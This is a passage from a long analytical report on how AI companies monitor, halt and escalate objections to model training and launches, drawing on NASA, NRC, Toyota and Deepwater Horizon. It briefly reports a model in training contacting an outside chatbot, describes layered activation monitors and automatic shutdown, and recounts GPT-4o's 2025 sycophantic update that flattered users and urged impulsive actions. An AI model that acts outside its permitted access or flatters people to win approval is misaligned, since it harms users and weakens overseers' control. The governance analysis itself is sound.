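The figure of 20 minutes is an assumption, and the one case with a published timeline took much longer. In September 2026, after a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in about 12 minutes, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about 3 minutes later. According to CIOL, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because staff were confused about whether the monitoring system should have ended it automatically. If Control Room had existed and the reviewer had ordered a stop on acknowledging the alert, the model would have lost its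 output within 16 minutes of the original request, instead of running for about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The August rule was already in place. If this alert had the highest priority, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes, but they took five times as long. The procedure failed, and a faster switch would not have fixed it, because somebody still had to know that using the switch was their job.

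A drill would probably have exposed the confusion. OpenAI's first framework made its preparedness team responsible for managing safety drills, but in 2025 the company gave drills lower priority and turned to continuous red-teaming, in which people or models attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can show that a monitor misses an intrusion, but it is less likely to show that the reviewer who sees the alert thinks the machine will handle it.

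OpenAI's longer-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress in a letter that its engineers were working on this. The Next Web noted that stops still depended on people in early September. By November, a monitor could instruct Control Room to stop a job by itself, depending on how serious the problem looked.

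The AI Kill Switch Act, which was in a congressional committee in September, would let the secretary of homeland security order a model shut down after certain incidents. Such an order might end a prolonged emergency at a company that refused to act, but it would come far too late for an incident that unfolds in an hour.

### False alarms and the price of monitoring

An automatic stop is no more reliable than the alarm that triggers it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and 2 of them are dangerous. A monitor catches both but also flags 0.5% of the harmless sessions, or about 50, so only 2 of 52 alarms are genuine. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, staff would spend more than 17 hours a day checking them and would soon stop taking them seriously.

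OpenAI deals with this by monitoring in stages. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the investigators cleared 90% of the false alarms in the example and kept both real ones, staff would receive 7 alarms a day and could check them in under two and a half hours.

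Better monitoring also makes automatic stops cheaper. Suppose each false stop wastes $5,000 of computing time before a person can reverse it. With 50 false stops a day, stopping automatically costs $250,000 a day and is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $125,000 of harm in each of the two real cases. With 5 false stops a day, it needs to prevent only $12,500 of harm in each. A company could let the monitor stop a job immediately where a real incident would be very damaging, such as contact with an outside network, and page a person about the rest.

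OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference being monitored, though the share varies widely between workloads. This gives the company a constant incentive to monitor less. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest RL runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model in its GPT-5.6 series, and for every use of Astra with tools. Anyone authorized to exempt a run from these rules has some control over halts, because an unmonitored run will not set off an alarm.

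Outsiders can't yet judge how well any of this works. OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops were mistakes, according to CIOL. A low number of stops could mean that the models behave well, that the monitors miss things, or that employees hesitate to act on what they see.

### Industries where any worker may stop the job

Car makers have much more experience letting junior staff stop expensive work. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. If the leader doesn't fix the problem or cancel the alarm before the car reaches the end of that work area, the line stops.

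Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992) reports that a worker at the plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Stops were usually short enough for the line to run about 95% of the time. Jeffrey Liker's *The Toyota Way* (2004) explains that Toyota also limits how far a stop spreads by dividing its lines into segments with a few cars waiting between them, so one segment can stop for several minutes before the next runs out of work.

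Toyota's managers worry when workers pull the cord less often. In *Toyota Kata* (2009), Mike Rother describes a plant where pulls fell from about 1,000 per shift to 700. The plant's president called a meeting of all employees and told them that either they were having problems and not asking for help, or they were having fewer problems and the plant had more staff than it needed to answer calls. An AI company could likewise ask why a team had gone three months without a stop.

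Georgetown also made an exception that turned out badly. When the plant began receiving faulty seats, managers let the affected cars continue down the line because everyone already knew about the problem, workers could finish the rest of the car without the right seat, and waiting for a replacement would have delayed production too long. These reasons were sensible, but unfinished cars accumulated outside and the plant lost much of the pressure to find the cause. An AI team that keeps getting the same harmless-looking alert will be tempted to exempt it for similar reasons.

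These numbers don't prove that the cord caused Toyota's quality, since its plants differed from others in many ways. Stopping work is also easier in car assembly than in frontier AI training. The worker can usually see the fault, a stop lasts a minute or two, and everybody pulls the cord, so nobody stands out. The person who stops a frontier training run may be the only one to do so that year, and her evidence may be an ambiguous log entry.

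In more hazardous industries, where a stop is rarer and costs more, workers often have the authority to stop work but don't use it. Many oil, gas and construction companies have a stop-work policy, which lets anyone halt a job that seems unsafe. Weber and colleagues (2018) examined what helps and hinders workers in using such a policy, in a paper whose title begins "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". A worker who stops a job faces colleagues who have to wait, a contractor may fear losing the next contract, and if the stop prevents an accident, nobody sees that it did.

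*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline and found that they had stayed silent in about half of the situations in which they had a safety concern. Their reasons included fear of punishment and of damaging relationships with colleagues. Speaking up is a much smaller step than stopping a flight, so a formal right to stop work probably goes unused even more often.

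Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority on 20 April 2010, when gas and oil escaped from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. The US offshore drilling regulator, then called the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, concluded in its 2011 report that the crew's failure to stop work after multiple warnings had contributed to the blowout. One reason they didn't stop was that they accepted a mistaken theory of why an abnormal pressure test result that day was harmless. People who don't believe they are in danger are unlikely to use their authority to stop, which is a reason to decide in advance which readings require a stop.

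The US Coast Guard's report of the same year found failures more like OpenAI's in September. The rig's gas detectors did not automatically shut down the engines, and the bridge crew had no training or procedure for when to shut them down by hand. Several gas alarms sounded, but nobody did. The Coast Guard thought a prompt shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. Command was divided between the captain and the manager in charge of drilling, and during the emergency the captain asked the manager's permission to disconnect the rig from the well. A technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers had set the general alarm not to sound automatically because they didn't want false alarms to wake people at night.

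### Mistaken stops, scope and restarts

A company that wants junior staff to stop dangerous work has to accept that many stops will be mistaken. If the engineer on Sunday morning halts a harmless test, her manager shouldn't hold it against her, and the cost of the idle chips should come out of a central budget instead of her team's. A written promise not to punish her isn't enough, because she will give more weight to what happened to the last person who stopped something. The protection needn't cover stops made in bad faith. With a log of who stopped what, and why, the company could spot an employee who kept halting a rival team's experiments.

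The policy can also do harm if managers use it to shift blame. After an accident they can say that anyone could have stopped the work, even though they set the deadline that discouraged everyone from doing so. Automatic stops reduce this problem because no employee has to risk their career to stop the work, but the company still has to decide how sensitive to make the monitor.

Limiting how much a single stop can halt reduces the harm from a mistaken one. Control Room is well suited to this, since a stop applies only to what is running under one job's number. The engineer could have the power to stop any single job, while a stop to all work with a particular model would need a duty officer whom she can reach at any hour. Stopping a model that customers already rely on requires more care. If a hospital uses one to help run its network, cutting it off without warning could harm patients, so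 the company should prepare a fallback, such as an older model, before an emergency.

After a serious alarm, someone outside the project team should decide whether work can restart, based on the monitor's evidence and not only the team's account of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long sessions that can pause a model when it seems to be getting around a limit its user has set. The user then reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is quick, and it is reasonable when the user would bear most of the harm. It is a poor rule when the model may be attacking outsiders, because the user wants the work finished and may conclude too easily that nothing is wrong.

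Restarting can also cause harm. In an ordinary service outage at OpenAI, an automatic safety device had paused part of the system that assigns computing power to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and disrupted the service for about 30 minutes. A halted AI agent could cause a similar problem if it resumes with a list of pending actions and information that is hours old. The head of safety's deputy should therefore have the team clear the model's pending actions before the hospital-network test resumes, and should watch the first few minutes of the restarted test with the engineer who stopped it.

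## Escalating and resolving a disagreement

People may still disagree about whether work should go ahead after someone halts it or asks for a halt. Suppose the hospital-network model is due to launch on Monday 8 March 2027. The tester got attack code from it in 4 of 100 attempts, and the limit is 1 in 100. On the Thursday before the launch, the tester asks for two weeks to build the filter. The project lead calls the test unrealistic, and the head of safety, who must approve the launch, is inclined to agree.

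The tester now has to take the matter to someone with more authority. The next step depends on the company's procedure and the kind of objection he has.

### Broken rules and disputed judgements

An employee may object that the company is breaking its own rules, or that it is following them but judging a risk badly. If the project lead had hidden the test results from the head of safety, an investigator could find this out by checking who received them. But the head of safety has seen the results, and if he approves the launch because he believes the true rate is within the limit, he may be wrong without having broken a rule. The tester then needs someone with the knowledge and authority to reconsider his judgement.

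Under Anthropic's policy, the main reporting channel is for suspected noncompliance, which staff can report anonymously or by name to either the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to update the board every quarter on these reports, including any it could not substantiate. Without these updates, the executives who dismiss a report would also decide whether the board hears of it.

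The channel is of little use to someone who thinks the company has misjudged a risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, made a similar point in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), calling the policy partial because it covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The channel has probably become less useful for such concerns since Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, because with fewer fixed rules, fewer mistakes count as breaches.

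Anthropic staff can dispute a judgement by commenting on a draft Risk Report, and their comments eventually reach the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Few companies promise to pass internal criticism to that level. But nobody has to answer a comment, the board normally sees it only after the executives have approved the report, and a tester who objects to an imminent launch can't wait for the next report.

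OpenAI (2026) handles reports of misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" differently under its Raising Concerns Policy. It investigates reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge each report within two business days, checks that the investigator has no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. The compliance team and subject-matter experts review AI Safety Concerns, but OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they can close the matter. Otherwise, they can pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

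That review would help if nobody had shown the head of safety the test results, but much less if he had read them and drawn the wrong conclusion. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the separate category for safety concerns but notes that the policy gives an employee who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct path to the SSC.

OpenAI also puts some breaches in the slower category. Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed as an AI Safety Concern, while intentional violations of OpenAI's AI policies count as misconduct. In the framework, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" reported noncompliance. An employee who suspects that a team accidentally skipped a required test can't tell from the two documents whether to expect an investigation.

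| Channel | What it serves | Who hears the objection | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: noncompliance report | Breaches | The RSO or another executive; a board member if it concerns the RSO | "Promptly" |
| Anthropic: comments on a draft Risk Report | Disputed judgements | The CEO and the RSO, then the board and the trust | None stated |
| OpenAI: misconduct report | Breaches, including intentional violations of AI policies | An investigation team | Two business days to acknowledge; normally 30 days for an update |
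| OpenAI: AI Safety Concern | Disputed judgements and some breaches | Compliance and experts; possibly leadership, the SAG or the SSC | None stated |

None of these channels expressly pauses the work while someone considers the objection.

Members of a reviewing body such as the SAG can also disagree among themselves, and the SAG's chair can settle the group's view. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but it does not require the chair to record a minority view or send it to the leadership. A member who disagreed with the chair could file an AI Safety Concern like any other employee, but compliance might then refer it back to the SAG.

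### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA built its procedure after two accidents in which engineers' worries did not reach, or did not persuade, the people in charge. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued that cold weather might cause rubber seals to fail. Thiokol's managers first supported them, then reversed the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' opposition. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

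In January 2003, NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wanted images of the shuttle Columbia in orbit because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. When managers declined to obtain them, he wrote a sharp email explaining the danger but didn't send it. He told investigators he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven people.

Under the procedure NASA later adopted, now called formal dissent, a project team member can respond to a decision that goes against them by agreeing, disagreeing but supporting the decision, or disagreeing and asking for a higher-level review. The last option is for issues important enough to need a senior manager's attention. If time permits, the two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management,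 and the level above that is notified. In an emergency, they can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. The manager records the decision and gives it to the dissenter, who can keep appealing as far as NASA's Administrator.

These rules address both failures. Notifying two levels makes it harder for a middle manager to keep an objection from the people making the final decision, as happened with Challenger. Under the rules, an engineer in Rocha's position is supposed to take an objection up the chain of command, so doing so would no longer count as jumping it.

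In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two officials recorded their objections in writing but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. They mostly agreed with Griffin about how the foam might behave, but disagreed about whether to risk losing the vehicle. Discovery returned safely, although one safe flight can't show whether the risk was worth taking.

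### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for objections before and after a decision. An employee asked to sign off on a draft document can use the non-concurrence process to refuse and explain why in writing. Managers must respond before the agency issues the document, and the objection stays in the file with their response.

If the agency has already taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel of uninvolved staff reviews it, and the employee may propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can then appeal, usually to the agency's most senior career official.

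Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. In January 2012 he filed a non-concurrence about how the agency was treating new evidence on nearby earthquake faults. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion, arguing that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that important equipment could withstand the stronger shaking suggested by that evidence. The panel disagreed with him, the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running throughout.

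Peck's was the second such opinion that the NRC numbered in 2013, although more than half the year had passed and the agency had nearly 4,000 employees. Filings are evidently rare, so a similar procedure probably wouldn't overwhelm a company's managers. The low number also makes a success rate hard to interpret. If managers reject nine of ten objections, the objections may be weak, or the managers may be defending their earlier decisions. A more informative measure is whether the written answers address the objector's evidence, and Peck at least received answers that outsiders could later read.

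A formal right to dissent hasn't removed the fear of using it. The NRC reported in its *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns and Differing Views* (2018) that some employees who had raised concerns or differing views believed they had suffered for it. Their belief doesn't prove retaliation, since people who lose an argument may blame a later disappointment on it. But colleagues who hear these stories will act on them whether or not they are true.

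### One dispute from objection to answer

The tester starts by writing a one-page objection on Thursday afternoon. He sets out what he found, why it matters, what he wants the company to do and what evidence would change his mind. He could send it by himself, which is quick, and sensible if the other side controls his job. Or he could write a joint statement with the project lead, as NASA prefers. This takes longer, but each side has to accept the other's description of the dispute, and whoever hears the dispute doesn't have to work out what they agree on.

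The tester could also stay anonymous. Anonymity protects people who report misconduct by a superior, but it works badly in a technical dispute when everyone knows who ran the test. An anonymous objector also can't easily defend the evidence, though OpenAI's Integrity Line reduces that problem by letting compliance staff exchange messages with anonymous reporters. The tester signs his name, and by Friday 5 March he and the project lead have a joint statement. They agree that the model wrote working code 4 times in 100.

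The statement also separates two questions that they had been arguing about together. The first is whether requests like those of real attackers would succeed as often as the tester's, which more testing can answer. The second is whether, if so, the company should launch anyway and rely on catching and banning attackers. That depends on how much risk is acceptable, which testing can't settle. Until they separate the two questions, the project lead can answer each new result by saying the risk is worth taking, and each argument about risk by saying the test is unrealistic.

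Testers from another team take the factual question. Before they start, everyone agrees on what a realistic request looks like and how many to try. The two questions can't be fully separated here, because deciding how determined the imagined attacker should be is partly a decision about which risks matter. Over the weekend the testers write 300 new requests, and 9 of them (3%) produce working code. That result is compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 5.6%, so the model very probably exceeds the limit.

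Whoever decides how much risk is acceptable needs to be accountable for that decision. The tester knows the most about the model's behaviour, but that expertise doesn't entitle him to decide how much danger hospitals should bear. The project lead is no more entitled to decide, and will benefit if the launch goes ahead.

The objector's manager or the next one up can hear a dispute quickly and knows the background, but may have helped make the decision. A panel of uninvolved experts, as at the NRC, is better at settling facts but needs time to learn the case. Directors are under less pressure to meet launch targets but usually know less about the technology. In this case, the head of safety has already said which way he leans, so he gives evidence and the chief executive hears the dispute. The chair of the board's safety committee receives the joint statement at the same time as the chief executive,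 and can intervene before the launch if necessary.

The company sets a deadline of Wednesday 10 March at 5 p.m. Without one, the project lead would have no reason to hurry if the launch goes ahead by default, and the tester could keep asking for more evidence if it waits by default. Five or six days is reasonable for a dispute about one release, while a disagreement about how to define a dangerous capability might need two months. The 14 months the NRC took in Peck's case would be too long for either. The rule should also cover missed deadlines. In this company, a dispute that isn't resolved in time goes automatically to the board's safety committee.

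The NRC's two procedures differ on whether a disputed action must wait while an objection is reviewed. A non-concurrence holds up the document, but a differing professional opinion leaves the existing decision in force. This difference makes sense because a single employee could otherwise suspend any settled policy for months. An AI company could likewise make new launches and training runs wait until the deadline, while letting models already in use continue to run unless the objection concerns an immediate danger.

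An automatic wait could allow the kind of filibuster that OpenAI's framework rules out, but most of the problem would be solved by limiting each dispute to one wait of at most five working days, which only the person hearing the dispute could extend. With this wait, the hospital-network model doesn't launch on Monday 8 March, and the rival launches first on the Wednesday. Launching second is a real disadvantage, but the company would also have launched second if it had accepted the tester's first report.

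On Wednesday the chief executive hears both sides for an hour. She postpones the general release until a filter passes a new test, but lets 12 vetted security firms use the model from Friday 12 March. She then writes down which facts she accepted, which arguments she rejected and why, and what she expects to happen. The tester's original page goes into the file unedited, because a summary by someone who disagreed with him would probably make his case sound weaker.

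Company lawyers may prefer to record a decision without reasons, since written reasons can help show in court that the company knew about a danger. That risk is serious, and it may make people write less frankly. But without reasons, the board can't review the decision properly, and the same people will repeat the same argument in the next dispute. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's reasoning, but its framework contains no promise that leaders will record why they rejected the SAG's advice.

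The tester gets the full decision that afternoon, before the company announces it to the team. He still thinks the limited release is a mistake, because one of the 12 firms had a serious break-in the year before. He has until Friday morning to appeal to the board's safety committee, but he decides to support the decision despite disagreeing with it, and the company records that too. If a company told an objector only that it had closed the case, in order to protect confidential information, he would not know whether anyone had understood his objection and would have more reason to take it outside the company.

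The filter is ready by Thursday 18 March. None of 300 new attempts gets past it, and the model launches on Monday 22 March, two weeks late.

In the last step, on 10 September, someone outside the tester's management chain compares his latest appraisal, pay and assignments with those of similar colleagues. OpenAI may check on people 30 to 45 days after closing certain misconduct cases, including those about retaliation. These checks are a good idea, but they don't expressly cover people who raise AI Safety Concerns, and they happen too early to catch a poor annual review or a missed promotion.

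### Legal protection for people who object

If the tester worked in California, SB 53 might protect him. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate.

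The difference between a breach and a disputed judgement therefore also matters in law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the tester would have a fairly strong claim if the framework contained the 1 in 100 limit and the company planned to ignore it. If the framework left the decision to the head of safety's judgement, the tester would have to show that he reasonably believed there was a danger on the scale the law describes. A 3% chance of obtaining attack code from a single request might or might not be enough.

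SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any the report accuses. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit to the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or telling staff about their rights every year. OpenAI may do these things in practice, but employees couldn't tell from the policy alone.

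Elsewhere in the United States, protection is weaker. As of AIWI's January 2026 assessment, Congress had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Someone who follows the company's advice and raises a concern internally first may therefore have less protection than someone who goes straight to the SEC. AIWI warns that companies' own anti-retaliation policies often create no enforceable rights, so they may not fill this gap.

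AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share may only reflect how common internal reporting is, so it doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier. If 95% of whistleblowers went to their employer first, a 90% share of the retaliation cases would mean that internal reporters were less likely to face retaliation than the rest.

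Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists annual notice of a company's whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. EU law can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances. OpenAI's policy gives as examples an authority's failure to act in time and an imminent danger to the public.

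### What employees say happened after they objected

Most of the public accounts concern OpenAI, partly because its former employees have been unusually willing to speak. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He disputes this and says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In a podcast interview that June, he said the company had earlier given him a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it fired him because of his concerns.

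In the same month, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for protection when they warn about risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns policy that October. The 2026 version allows employees to contact outside authorities without telling the company.

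A more serious case came before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about it by 20 House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about the breach.

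If the account is accurate, the warning reached people with the authority to act, and they rejected it. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay suggests that the employees' objection deserved more attention, although an attack is easier to detect once engineers have studied it. A written procedure would have required an executive to record "the tests must move fast" as the reason, in a file the board could read, though it would not have guaranteed a different decision.

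Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026, say they had also warned colleagues about possible new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking information about its designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before the dismissals, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the researcher.

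The two sides disagree about almost everything else. Korbak told the Journal that the company accused him of a breach of trust for using "unsanctioned channels". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says nobody put the reasons in writing or told him which messages were at fault. Wang says the company fired her over her access to an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. OpenAI says all three broke clear policies more than once, that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

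Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to fire the employees without seeing the evidence. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who has also raised a valid concern, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what someone shared. But the employees' account of the rules is troubling even if the firings were justified. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the SSC and the SAG, says the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was handling contact with METR. The three fear that their former colleagues must now guess what is allowed.

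OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy doesn't clearly distinguish permitted outside consultation from misconduct. It protects reports to public authorities, but METR, an outside evaluator, isn't one, and the policy lists using unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct. An employee who seeks an outside expert's opinion before objecting could therefore be fired for something they thought was part of their job.

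The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incident at Anthropic between its summer and November 2025 reviews. This could mean that employees were content, resolved their concerns internally, or kept quiet. In a general appeal on its website for companies to publish their policies, AIWI claims to have evidence that many of the AI employees it has studied don't know, understand or trust their employer's procedure.

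Two rules would make disputes like OpenAI's easier to resolve. A company could specify which outside experts safety staff may consult, what they may share and which messaging system they must use, and both sides would keep records. It could also require a director or an outside lawyer to review the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has formally objected within the past year. If the tester sent his 4 in 100 result to an approved evaluator through that system, the company could still discipline him for including customer data, but it would have to show the reviewer the message.

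## Overruling the reviewers: rules and documented cases

The chief executive in the hospital-network dispute accepted the tester's argument for a filter. She could also have listened, disagreed and launched on time. Almost every organisation with safety reviewers gives someone the power to overrule them, because reviewers make mistakes and no rule fits every case. If nobody can overrule the reviewers, managers who are sure they are right will probably break the rules, for example by not telling the reviewers about a project.

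In an override, the decision-maker goes ahead despite the reviewers' objection, which normally stays on file. In a bypass, nobody consults the reviewers, and there may be no record. In a rushed review, the reviewers have too few days to find the problem, and their approval looks like any other.

### Controlled and silent overrides

Suppose that during the two-week halt, criminals begin attacking hospitals through a flaw in widely used software. The model is good at finding such flaws, and 40 hospitals ask to use it on Friday 12 March. The head of safety refuses because the filter isn't ready. The chief executive thinks the hospitals would be worse off waiting, and overrules him.

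As a check on the override, she writes one page giving his objection in his own words and her reasons for rejecting it. She signs it as the person who accepts the risk and sends it to the chair of the board's safety committee before the hospitals get access. Their access ends on 19 March unless she renews it. In April, someone who had no part in the decision compares her expectations with what happened. The company publishes a summary once the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

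She could instead phone an engineer and tell him to switch on the access. The hospitals would get the model on the same day either way, and she would save perhaps an hour by not writing the page. But if she phones, the board can't intervene, nobody has to decide whether the access should continue, and in a year nobody will be able to say whether she was right.

### What the companies' policies require

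The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | For the SAG's advice; no stated duty to record why the leadership rejected it | The Risk Report explains whether the benefits justify the risks; no duty to answer internal criticism |
| A named person who accepts the risk | The CEO or a delegate | The CEO and the RSO |
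| Notice to the board | Not automatic; the SSC may demand reports | Promptly after approval, with the internal criticism attached |
| Expiry date | None | None, though a new Risk Report is due every three to six months |
| Later review | If evidence suggests that safeguards aren't working | For some decisions on internal use, in the next Risk Report |
| Publication | Reasons for major deployments, possibly redacted | A redacted Risk Report |

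Neither company has a separate procedure for overrides, so most of these entries come from general rules about decisions. OpenAI also requires a new review if a significant change in how it deploys a model means the old reports no longer apply. This requirement can limit how long a decision stands, but only if somebody notices the change.

Anthropic has a useful rule that it must track and report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, even temporary ones. It generally reports them in the next Risk Report, so if engineers switched off a filter for a week, Anthropic should disclose this publicly some months later. The weakness is that the CEO and the RSO, who may have approved the exception, also approve the report.

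The other large developers have published less. In their 2025 frameworks, Microsoft left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, while Google DeepMind referred to internal councils, Meta to senior decision-makers, and xAI to "owners" of particular risks. None of the four appears to have published rules for going ahead after a negative recommendation, though they may have internal ones.

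A company can also avoid an override by changing the rule. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would apply to the model. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model's weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. The argument is plausible and Anthropic published it, whereas most overrides come without a plausible public justification. But because Anthropic dropped the requirement so soon before it would have had to meet it, outsiders have reason to suspect that the deadline influenced the analysis.

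### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented AI case is the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect mental health and encourage risky behaviour.

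Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who were given the update with those of other users. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch it. The company later called this "the wrong call", without naming who made the decision.

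By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair.

Simon Willison, a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Willison (2025) is right, and a calculation with invented numbers helps to explain why. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flaw in their behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 10% of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious flaw is

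0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

Now the A/B test comes back positive. If 90% of sound updates pass such a test but only 30% of flawed ones do, the chance of a flaw falls from 24% to about 10%, and launching becomes easier to defend. But people tend to like being flattered, and if sycophantic updates pass as often as sound ones, a positive result leaves the chance of a flaw at 24%.

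OpenAI had made this problem worse during training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of ratings to help judge the result. The testers were the only part of the process that relied on neither what users liked nor automated tests, which weren't designed to detect sycophancy.

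This was an override in a weak sense, since the testers had not recommended a halt and had no formal way to do so. At the time, only tests for direct harm, mostly by malicious users, could block a launch. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The Preparedness Framework wouldn't have helped either, because it covers only severe harm and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked risks ten days before the update.

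OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the quantitative results look good. Its account is unusually detailed, and it is credible because it goes against the company's interest. But it gives only the company's side and omits the number of testers who objected. Outsiders also can't check whether anybody has used the new rule.

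### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

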